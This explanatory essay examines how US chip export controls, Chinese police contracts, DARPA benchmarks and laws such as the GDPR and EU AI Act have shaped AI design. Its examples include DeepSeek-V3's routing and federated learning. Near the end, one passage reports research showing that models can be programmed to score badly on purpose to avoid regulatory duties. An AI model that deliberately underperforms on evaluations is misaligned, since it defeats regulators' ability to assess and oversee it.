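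The reasons for the controls then shifted towards general AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) still mentions surveillance in its introduction, but it bases its case for expanding the controls on "large dual-use AI foundation models", which could help to design weapons, plan operations and carry out cyberattacks. When the bureau announced a further rule in November 2026, it presented the rule as a protection for American "super intelligence" technology and did not mention surveillance. Later controls therefore have less to do with narrow AI. If the controls from 2023 onwards change how engineers build models, that is mainly evidence that governments' fears about general systems affect the design of later general systems.

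### What the H800 lacked

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore keep selling to China by slowing down the exchange, which it did in the H800, a version of its leading H100 chip. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report that "for regulatory compliance" the H800 was slower than the H100 at double-precision arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, and its links to neighbouring chips carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

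Both cuts make sense if the concern was supercomputers, which run physics calculations in double precision on thousands of connected chips. Neither cut would do much to hinder face recognition.

The slower links did matter for large language models, which are spread over many chips that have to swap partial results at every layer. In DeepSeek's installation, Nvidia's NVLink connected the eight H800s inside each machine, and InfiniBand, a network common in large computing centres, connected the machines. The export rule had slowed NVLink but not InfiniBand.

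This opening lasted about a year. The 2023 revision dropped the speed of the links as a test and added performance density, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. Performance density is a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. Total processing performance is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The strictest controls now covered any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and any with at least 1,600 and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

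Suppose a chip scores exactly 1,600. If it measures 200 square millimetres, its density is 8 and the strict limit applies. If the maker spreads the same performance over 800 square millimetres, the density falls to 2, and the chip escapes both the strict limit and a second, milder tier of control. The bureau wanted to stop buyers assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a forbidden one. The density test makes that expensive because chips below the limit need more silicon for the same work.

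The pressure on model design reversed within a year. In 2022 the law favoured chips with full arithmetic speed and slow links. In 2023 slow links stopped helping a chip to qualify, so a maker designing for China had to cut arithmetic speed instead. An AI design that made sense only on an H800 would have lost its advantage on the next generation of permitted chips.

### How DeepSeek fitted a model to the chip

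DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with 2,048 H800s running continuously.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts transformer. Most of its layers contain 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and one shared expert. A small router picks eight of the 256 for each token. DeepSeek divided the 256 experts into eight groups of 32 and put each group on a different machine. If a token's eight experts are on eight different machines, the token has to cross the slow network between machines eight times. But if two of them are on the same machine, the system can send the token there once and pass it between that machine's chips by NVLink.

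DeepSeek built this saving into the model by limiting each token to experts on at most four machines. A router choosing experts at random would use an average of about 5.3 machines per token, so the limit cuts traffic between machines by roughly a quarter, in addition to the reduction from sharing. It also rules out about five in six of the possible sets of eight experts, leaving about 70 trillion. The router learns to choose among these from the start of training.

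This is a change to the model itself that engineers made with their chips in mind. Zhao and colleagues present it as part of their response to the H800, but it is doubtful that the export rule was responsible. The limit reduces traffic over InfiniBand, which the rule did not restrict, and relies on NVLink being faster. On the H800, NVLink carries 200 gigabytes a second in each direction and InfiniBand carries 50, a ratio of four to one. On an unrestricted chip the ratio would be nine to one, which would make it even more worthwhile to send a token once over InfiniBand and pass it along over NVLink.

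The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives another reason for doubt. It calculates that NVLink on the H800 was fast enough for a token to use 3.2 experts on each machine without delay, or about 13 on four machines. V3 uses eight, so the links had spare capacity even at their reduced speed. DeepSeek might have chosen somewhat different numbers with H100s, but it would have faced the same problem and had the same solution available.

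The overlapping of computation and communication is more plausibly connected to the rule. DeepSeek's software splits the work into two batches, and the chips calculate on one while sending and receiving data for the other, so slow links delay the work less. In training, this occupied up to 20 of the processing units on each H800, which were then unavailable for calculation. Such overlap helps anyone with a large cluster, but it helps more when the links are slower.

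Low-precision training reduces both the calculation and the traffic. V3 does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where most models at the time used 16 bits. This halves the memory for the weights and the data that a chip sends when it passes a token to an expert. Small errors can accumulate at this precision, so DeepSeek gave a separate scale to each block of 128 values in the data passing through the network and to each 128-by-128 block of weights. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy compared with 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%.

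DeepSeek's engineers also devised an 8-bit number format that spaces values logarithmically. In tests on models of about seven billion parameters, it gave better accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats. They abandoned it because the chips were slow at logarithms, and converting the numbers could add an overhead of 50% to 100% to communication. This fits Hooker's argument, since the hardware determined which design was used, but the chips' slowness at logarithms did not come from either of the two cuts that turned the H100 into the H800.

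### Which choices the restrictions forced

| Design choice in V3 | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Not splitting individual matrices between chips during training | Forced by restricted chips | This method needs constant exchange inside a machine, and DeepSeek avoided it because NVLink was slow |
| Training on about 2,000 chips | Forced by restricted chips | The network could have taken 16,384; Zhao and colleagues blame policy and regulation |
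| At most four machines per token | Unclear | DeepSeek links it to the H800, but uncut chips would favour it at least as much |
| Overlapping computation and communication | Unclear | Slow links raise its value, but large clusters of any chip benefit |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | Useful to anyone | It saves memory and time, and Nvidia already supported it |
| Mixture of experts | Useful to anyone | It cuts the calculation per token and is older than the controls |
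| Compressed attention | Useful to anyone | It cuts the memory that long texts need |
| Predicting more than one token at a time | Useful to anyone | It made V3 produce text 1.8 times as fast |

The clearest case of a forced choice is DeepSeek's decision to train without tensor parallelism, a common method that splits each of a large model's matrices between several chips. This choice is also the least important for the proposal, because it affected how training was organised and not the finished model. DeepSeek could even run the model with tensor parallelism when it wanted faster answers.

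Mixture of experts is the most distinctive feature of V3's design, but it has the weakest connection with the rule. Developers that were not limited to H800s have used it too. Google was using it for translation in 2017, five years before the controls. The French company Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, and Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss followed in 2025.

DeepSeek's own arithmetic suggests that slow links are in fact a reason to avoid mixture of experts. Zhao and colleagues consider a system that gives each expert its own chip and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. At 50 gigabytes a second this takes

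3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50,000,000,000 ≈ 121 microseconds.

Overlapping two batches doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds. V3 has 61 layers, so each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, and the system can produce at most 67 tokens a second. With the links in Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which carry 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, the limit rises to about 1,200. Real systems fall short of these theoretical limits, but the figures show that the design gains more from fast links than most designs do. The cut to NVLink therefore did not lead DeepSeek to adopt it.

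Compressed attention is similar. V3 compresses the keys and values that a transformer has to store for a long text. They take about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or 7 gigabytes instead of 52 for a text of 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek had already developed the method for V2, the model before V3. Meta also had a reason to save memory, even though it could buy whatever chips it liked, and Llama reduces its storage in a different way, by letting several parts of the attention mechanism share keys and values.

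The number of chips may have mattered more than the links between them. DeepSeek had designed its network for up to 16,384 chips but, by its own account, could deploy only just over two thousand. A laboratory short of chips has a stronger motive to save computing power, and mixture of experts saves a great deal. V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token in training, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. On this view, the controls made DeepSeek pursue the design harder and earlier than a richer laboratory would have, though they did not create it.

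That is plausible but difficult to test. Start-ups everywhere are short of chips, often because they are short of money, and Zhao and colleagues name cost as the main obstacle for small teams. DeepSeek also benefits if people believe that ingenuity overcame the restrictions. If laboratories with plenty of chips later copied parts of V3, this would suggest that those parts were good on any hardware, though the controls might still partly explain when they were perfected.

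V3 therefore gives modest support to the idea that chip rules affect how engineers build general AI. The rule had the most influence on the training method and the size of the cluster. The four-machine limit does change the model itself, but it only adjusts the router in an otherwise familiar transformer, and the rule may have had nothing to do with it. The link from the face-recognition blacklist to these changes is weaker still, because the blacklist was at most one of several causes of the rule.

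### Huawei's chips and remote access

A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can use Chinese ones, or rent Nvidia's in another country. Chinese chips might favour operations that Nvidia's do not, and so influence model design differently, whereas rented Nvidia chips put the same pressures on design as Nvidia chips in California.

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. When DeepSeek released V3, it already recommended ways to run the model on Ascend chips and on chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, from the technology news site TechNode, reported in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to the company.

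This is a shift in where Chinese models run, but it is stronger evidence against separate designs than for them. Engineers had tailored V3 to the H800, and it then ran on two other makers' chips. Answering users' requests is also easier to move to other chips than training, which involves far more traffic between chips and can fail after weeks of work. A laboratory that trains on Nvidia chips and serves users on Huawei chips has good reason to choose a design that works on both.

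The chip designers may be converging too. Zhao and colleagues end most parts of their account with requests for future hardware, including chips that apply a separate scale to each small block of numbers and a single network to replace NVLink and InfiniBand. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already provide the block scaling. For the single network, Zhao and colleagues mention industry standards under development and Huawei's Unified Bus. If Nvidia and Huawei both provide what large mixture-of-experts models need, their hardware will favour much the same models.

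Renting became harder in November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip limits through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) sets out the details. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across all the chips in one data centre or in several linked ones. An H800 scores about 15,800, so some 760 of them would reach it. The cluster that trained V3 had 2.7 times that many.

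The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for customers based in the United States. Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommenders, which suggests that the bureau worries less about at least one kind of narrow AI than about general models.

The controls could affect system architecture. Because the bureau adds linked data centres together, Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. Political boundaries would then determine which machines can work together on one task, but not what sort of model runs on them.

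The reported effect on Chinese laboratories is delay. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times in November 2026, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. The forecast does not describe a new kind of model. It comes from people with an interest in the outcome, and a laboratory arguing against a rule may overstate the harm.

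### Separate designs or only delay

So far, Chinese and American developers have built similar models despite having different supplies of chips. Some Chinese research programmes avoid language models altogether, but the leading Chinese systems are mixture-of-experts models with some form of efficient attention, as are many American and European ones. Hybrid models have also appeared in both China and the United States. The designs of the best American models are secret, so they could still differ.

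The separation has also been incomplete. Chinese laboratories bought H800s legally for about a year and kept renting better chips abroad, so they mostly still designed for Nvidia hardware. The years from 2022 to 2026 are therefore a poor test of how a separate chip supply would affect model design. A fair test would require laboratories to train several generations of models on Huawei chips alone.

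Even then, Moonshot's expected delay could lead to a bolder design or to a smaller version of the usual one. A laboratory with less computing power improves its current design more slowly, which gives a rival design more time to catch up. But the shortage also makes it harder to run the large trials that would show whether the rival works at scale, and AI that writes kernels reduces the need for a new design by making it easier to run an existing one on an unfamiliar chip.

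Delay can affect design by changing who builds the first AGI. Suppose a Chinese and an American laboratory are a few months apart and would build different systems. A rule that delays one of them by a year would then determine which design comes first, even if neither laboratory changes its plans. This effect matters only if the designs differ, and on present evidence Chinese and American designs differ mostly in details.

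Data centres that were already selling significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If the bureau refuses most of these licences, the models that Chinese laboratories begin training after that date will be the first for which Huawei's chips are the main option at every stage. Comparing their layers, number formats and routing with those of models from laboratories that can still buy from Nvidia could show whether a separate design has emerged.

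## How government buyers, research funders and benchmarks steer AI

While the United States was blacklisting Chinese makers of face recognition, Chinese police forces were buying from the same industry. A large customer can steer a technology because it provides money and sometimes data, and decides what counts as success. A police force that orders software for finding suspects in street video pays for the engineers, may let them use its footage to train the software, and sets the number of false matches it will accept. The supplier can then use what it has learned to sell a shop a similar system that follows customers from aisle to aisle.

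Research funders have a comparable influence. Most choose a task and a way of scoring it without specifying a design, and researchers move towards whichever design scores best.

### Police purchases of face recognition

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) followed this kind of demand through the Chinese face-recognition industry. They used a database of news reports to count 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. They matched these with almost three million government contracts and with the official software registrations of 7,837 companies, only 14% of which had won a contract.

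Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) had 18 more episodes of unrest, police there signed roughly 0.7 more face recognition contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and most of the increase came in the quarter after it.

A fast-growing city might have both more unrest and more money for police technology, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for unrest caused partly by chance. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may affect whether a local protest goes ahead, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere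 that day. The researchers then estimated how purchases responded to the unrest these predictors explained.

| Effect | Simple estimate | Estimate using the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest on police purchases of face recognition, next quarter | +0.20 standard deviations | +0.35 to +0.38 |
| Unrest on police purchases of cameras, next quarter | +0.42 to +0.44 standard deviations | +0.56 to +0.60 |
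| First police contract after unrest on a company's software, two years later | +10.7 products | +9.3 products |
| of which for government | +3.5 | +3.1 |
| of which for commercial customers | +5.1 | +3.7 |

The weather-based estimate for face recognition is probably too high. The method splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 random splits was 0.24, close to the simple estimate. Adjusting for local income, population and government revenue made little difference.

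It is harder to measure whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues found that weather that usually leads to unrest had about a quarter less effect where police had previously bought one standard deviation more face recognition. Face recognition purchases by other public bodies, such as banks, hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so more modern local government is unlikely to explain the result. But the police did not buy at random, and two of the four versions of the police estimate are statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

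The effect on the companies matters most for the proposal about AGI. Beraja and colleagues looked at each company's first police contract from a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years of that contract, the company had released about ten more products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Its output had not been growing unusually fast beforehand.

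Any government contract might help a company, so the researchers also compared police contracts with contracts from other agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. Companies with police contracts gained 9.8 more products over two years. The difference fell to 4.0, with a margin of error that included zero, after the researchers adjusted for company size and contract value. When they used the weather to predict unrest, the difference was 4.1, with a margin of error that excluded zero. Adjusting for contract value may remove part of the real effect, since money is one of the ways a contract helps. Even so, part of the apparent benefit of police contracts may come from larger companies winning larger contracts.

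Police contracts also made companies three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than other contracts did, though the data contain only 176 export deals.

### Reusing government data

A police contract can include something that few private customers have, such as video of the same faces from many angles. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, explain why this could help with commercial products. Leaving aside other differences between companies and contracts, their model is:

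commercial products = F(G, P, S, N₁)

government products = H(G, P, S, N₂)

Government data (G), private data (P) and shared tools (S) appear in both equations because a company can use them for both kinds of product at once. N₁ and N₂ are the staff and equipment devoted to each kind. A contract therefore takes engineers away from commercial work but gives the company data and trained algorithms it can reuse. The model does not determine which effect is larger.

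The researchers compared companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with many high-resolution cameras per person with companies whose first contract came from one with few. Over three years, the data-rich contracts led to 1.9 more commercial products (20.2%) and 2.9 more government products (51.9%) than the data-poor ones. The commercial gain remained after the researchers controlled for the contract's value, the area's wealth and the work required, and when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may matter most.

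The number of cameras is only a proxy, because the study has no data on what footage the engineers received. For a sense of scale, one contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Companies with data-rich contracts were also older and better funded from the start, though before the contracts their output had been following a similar path to that of the other companies.

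Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, called this paper and its companion the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important effects on commercial AI. Together, the two papers provide the best-measured case of narrow AI's political effects influencing AI development. They connect unrest, purchases and new products in the same places and companies, and they use the weather's effect on unrest as something close to an experiment.

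However, this feedback leads from face recognition to more face recognition. Beraja and colleagues count a new product the same whether it contains an original kind of neural network or a familiar one adapted for shops, and they describe the products as generally small inventions. They also couldn't tell whether the contracts drew effort away from other kinds of AI or only made work on face recognition grow faster.

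To connect these contracts with AGI, someone would have to trace the companies' engineers, data or profits into the training of general models, and then find a design choice that similar companies without police contracts did not make. No such choice is obvious in the leading Chinese language models, which closely resemble American ones.

### How a military funder made scores the measure of progress

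In the 1980s, the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had a much broader effect on AI research. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the episode from 45 interviews, archives and a database of 90,000 papers. For decades, DARPA had given a few leading AI groups large grants with hardly any conditions, which senior language researchers remember as "patient money" in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they judged it by how nervous the speakers were and how other grant-holders reacted.

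Then the market for expert systems collapsed. These were narrow AI systems that applied hand-written if-then rules to tasks such as working out which loans a bank customer could get. Companies promised to do the same for harder problems such as medical diagnosis, but the rules failed in unexpected ways. One system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule connecting the disease with sex. By the late 1980s, start-ups were closing and researchers could no longer count on unconditional grants.

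In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Teams would test their systems on recordings the systems had not processed before. The team that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods.

The first competition, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's system used hand-written rules, while the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics from recorded speech to find the most probable words. BBN's system won narrowly, although linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model beat the rule-based system decisively.

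Researchers now call a test of this kind a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists a benchmark's four parts: a problem, a standard dataset divided into training and test examples, a scoring method, and a public ranking. The paper attributes the spread of benchmarks to DARPA's authority and money, and says that benchmarks helped AI move from hand-written rules to machine learning.

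This history comes closer than the Chinese contracts to showing the whole chain from narrow AI's effects to the design of general systems. Narrow AI disappointed its buyers, a funder changed what it rewarded, and researchers moved to a different family of designs, which includes today's language models. The transformer first succeeded in 2017 on benchmarks for translation, one of the narrow tasks that DARPA had earlier funded in this way.

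But nobody can know how speech recognition would have developed in the 1980s without Sears. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s and needed faster computers and more recordings, which were coming anyway. The competition probably convinced researchers sooner, but any company trying to sell dictation software would have had good reason to notice which method made fewer mistakes. The collapse of the expert systems market also may not count as a social or political effect of narrow AI, since it happened mainly because the systems didn't work well enough.

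### Measuring how narrow the field has become

AI research remained varied at first despite benchmarks. In the 1990s and 2000s, several very different methods came into fashion in turn, and all were reasonably accurate with the data and computers of the time. Researchers also valued qualities besides accuracy. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learned from little data. Tables that list only accuracy have since largely replaced these graphs.

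Koch and Peterson searched papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches to AI. Publications on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, grew very rapidly from 2013, after a large neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Publications on the other approaches stagnated. Their figures show that these rivals lost share in a growing field rather than falling in absolute numbers, although Koch and Peterson say that they "effectively faded away". The data end before large language models became the centre of AI research.

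Career incentives explain part of this. If researchers need a record score to publish, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best system. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* also describes a feedback loop in which benchmarks favour deep learning because it is so good at raising accuracy, and researchers rely on benchmarks more because they find deep learning hard to assess in any other way. This loop gives deep learning increasing returns that don't depend on chips or software.

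Other research measures the diversity of topics. One common measure squares each topic's share of the papers, adds the squares and divides one by the total. Ten equal topics give a score of 10. If one topic has 55% of the papers and nine others have 5% each, the score is about 3, as it would be for three equal topics.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) applied several measures of diversity to AI preprints. Diversity rose while researchers were taking deep learning into new areas, then stagnated and perhaps began to decline. Companies covered a narrower range of topics than universities and public bodies, and focused more on language, vision and information retrieval. Elite American universities that worked closely with companies also had comparatively narrow profiles.

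This is fairly weak evidence about design, because researchers could change the topics they study without changing the kind of neural network they use, and vice versa.

Companies have also taken over more of the field. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Industry also hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. If companies study fewer topics than universities do, this shift would narrow the field even if neither group changed its interests.

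Companies now set more of the goals of AI research. Koch and Peterson argue that large technology firms replaced the government as the most important outside influence on AI, and that these firms had more resources than the government but less incentive to explore alternatives. Google and Facebook earned much of their money from narrow systems that ranked search results, posts and advertisements. Those profits paid for larger models, which is one of the clearest contributions of narrow AI to general AI, but they didn't determine how those models were designed.

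### The goal lottery

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) extends Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery from the choice of designs to the choice of goals. In a goal lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of luck, circumstances or incentives, although its scientific, engineering or social merits don't justify it. One example is OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Another is the pursuit of record benchmark scores, which bring money and reputation even when they poorly predict how a model performs in use.

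The argument's first claim, that incentives influence the goal, is easy to accept. The same is true of almost every research goal, because researchers need salaries and equipment. The second claim, that the goal lacks merit, depends more on values. Economic usefulness may be a poor definition of intelligence, but customers can reasonably want it.

The people who set the rules of a popular benchmark have some influence over system architecture, though paying customers probably have more. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that the software around a model can raise its score a great deal. Developers have a reason to build better memory into the model if a ranking accepts only the standard software, but they can leave memory to the surrounding software if the ranking allows any software.

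The choice of test matters most when two designs perform similarly. *Position* (2026) cites research in which the winning method often depended on the test set, and chance differences between training runs could be larger than the reported improvement. This could affect a choice of architecture. After Olmo Hybrid's first stage of training, a laboratory that cared mainly about code would have preferred the ordinary transformer, while one that cared mainly about predicting web text would have preferred the hybrid.

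Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that new tests will solve the problem. ARC-AGI was meant partly to encourage a wider range of approaches, but media attention turned it into another test on which people compete for the top score.

### Whether concentration shuts out better ideas

A field can also concentrate on one approach because it works. Deep learning was unpopular before 2012, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that most machine-learning researchers did not anticipate its rise. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson credits benchmarks with overcoming the stigma, and thinks the change might otherwise have taken many more years. A small group could use benchmarks to show that an unfashionable method worked, because the scores didn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

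*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised researchers to lock their test data away, because people who keep trying to improve their scores on the same examples can end up with methods that work only on those. Researchers published the data instead, and the field still made progress.

The recent adoption of hybrid models supports this more optimistic view, since transformers already dominated when the hybrids began to outscore them.

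However, benchmarks help an unfashionable idea only if its advantages raise the score. Being easier to inspect, for example, does not raise a model's score on a test of accuracy. Scale is also a bigger obstacle than in 2012, when a university team could win ImageNet. Someone whose idea works only in a very large model now has to persuade one of a few companies to pay for the training.

Governments are also starting to use benchmarks to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act relies on them to help classify general models that pose systemic risks, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings. DARPA offered a grant for a high score, whereas a high score under the Act can bring extra duties. Developers could then have a reason to make their models score badly on purpose, and the review cites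 research showing that developers can program models to do so.

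## How laws and public backlash reach into AI design

A developer that lowers a model's test score to escape legal duties has to change how it trains the model. Most AI laws affect other parts of a system. A shop camera system that recognises known thieves, for example, has five layers. The training data are the photographs of faces the network learned from, and the model architecture is the network's internal design. Post-training might mean extra training on images from the shop's own cameras. The surrounding software stores the results and shows each match to a guard. The permitted uses might include looking for thieves but not guessing customers' moods.

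These layers correspond roughly to the three versions of the proposal. Rules about training data, post-training or permitted uses mostly support the weak version, and rules about the surrounding software can support the middle one. Only a rule that changes the model architecture would support the strong version.

| Rule | Layers it mainly affects | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law | Training data, surrounding software | Applied since 2018 |
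| EU ban on scraping pictures for face databases | Training data | Applied since February 2025 |
| EU limits on live face recognition by police | Permitted uses | Applied since February 2025 |
| EU rules for recommender feeds | Surrounding software | Applied to the largest platforms since 2023 |
| US military directive on autonomous weapons | Surrounding software, permitted uses | Reissued in 2023 |
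| EU rules for high-risk AI | Training data, surrounding software | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU rules for general models | Testing, documentation and security | Applied since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | Took effect in January 2026 |
| China's rules for generative AI | Training data, post-training, surrounding software | Took effect in August 2023 |
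| US order on political neutrality | Post-training, surrounding software | Issued in July 2025 for federal purchases |

None of these rules prescribes a model architecture. An older US rule comes closer by requiring lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal, which is easier with a simple scoring formula than with a large neural network. The rule gives lenders a legal reason to prefer simpler models, but it has had no visible influence on general models.

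### Laws that began with narrow AI

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more than AI, but it restricts the profiling that targeted advertising depends on. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) compared European firms' use of cloud computing with that of similar American firms. It estimated that two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than they would have without the law.

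This is a large effect on the amount of data firms keep, but it is weak evidence of an effect on design, because a firm can train the same kind of model on fewer records. The law may have had more influence on who builds AI. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the GDPR took effect, and that the remaining business became more concentrated. A company that holds its own data, such as Google, depends less on such suppliers.

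The GDPR later affected the training data of general models. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator intervened. Meta went ahead in May 2025, after notifying users and offering them a way to object. The law delayed Meta's use of this data by about a year, but Meta kept its model design.

Limits on face recognition have sometimes forced companies to delete whole models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete customers' pictures it had used without proper consent and the face-recognition models it had trained on them. Facebook closed its face-recognition system the same year and deleted more than a billion face templates, after paying $650 million to settle a case under an Illinois privacy law. Deleting a small face-recognition model costs little, but having to delete a leading general model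 could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers have a strong reason to record where their data came from.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the EU's main AI law, lists nine prohibited practices. One is indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. Another is live biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions, though phones can still use the same facial recognition networks to unlock.

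Rules for recommender feeds affect the software around the model. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. A platform can comply by adding a second way to rank posts and a switch between the two, without changing its main ranking model.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To comply, engineers may add a step where an operator approves a target, or a control that stops an attack. These features change the system's architecture, and the change could last because armed forces keep equipment for decades. But developers of general agents also ask users to approve risky actions, and they have commercial reasons to do so, since an agent that deletes a customer's files without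 asking is hard to sell.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are the nearest real equivalent to the requirement that the invented benefits office's software leave a traceable record. They cover systems that sort job applications, score exams or decide who gets a loan or a public benefit. Providers have to build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system. These rules do not apply yet, and most of the technical standards that would tell engineers how to comply are unfinished. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

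### Learning on phones

Privacy pressure may have changed system architecture most clearly in phone keyboards. A keyboard suggests better words if it learns from what people type, but people type passwords, medical details and love letters. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues at Google described a way to learn from this text without collecting it, which they called federated learning, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

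A server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone trains it on its own text and returns the new weights, and the server combines them:

w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ.

Here wₖ stands for the weights from phone k, nₖ is the number of examples on that phone, and n is the total across all phones. If a phone with 300 examples sets a weight to 0.8 and a phone with 100 sets it to 0.4, the new value is 0.7. The server then sends out the new model and the process repeats. Since weights can still reveal something about the text they were trained on, engineers often add encryption that lets the server read only the combined result.

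Federated learning moved training from a data centre to users' phones, with little change to the model. The early Google keyboard model trained this way was an ordinary, small recurrent network.

It is less clear that law caused the move to federated learning. McMahan and colleagues first circulated their paper in February 2016, two months before the EU adopted the GDPR and more than two years before firms had to comply. They linked the method to the principle that companies should collect only the data they need, which appeared in a 2012 White House privacy report that had no legal force. Google also used federated learning on phones in the United States, which had no comparable federal law. The method had technical advantages too, since phones hold more data than users would want to upload and a model on the phone works without a connection.

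The timing does not rule out a legal influence, because engineers can respond to a law before it takes effect and the EU had been debating the GDPR since 2012. The best evidence would be a comparison of European and American firms' use of federated learning before and after the GDPR, like the one Demirer and colleagues made for data storage. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to conclude that public concern about privacy contributed to the design of federated learning and that legal requirements probably did not determine it.

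Hospitals offer a stronger case, because confidentiality rules often make it difficult to pool patients' records. Dayan and colleagues (2021) used federated learning to train a shared model across 20 institutions while each kept its own records. The model predicted how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 would need. It scored on average 16% higher on a standard measure of accuracy than models trained at a single site, so the hospitals got much of the benefit of a common dataset.

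Leading general models are too large to run on a phone. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, roughly a hundred times the working memory of a good phone. Phones can run small language models, but people who want the best answers send their questions, including very private ones, to a data centre. Privacy pressure changed where keyboard software is trained, but it has not kept general AI on the phone.

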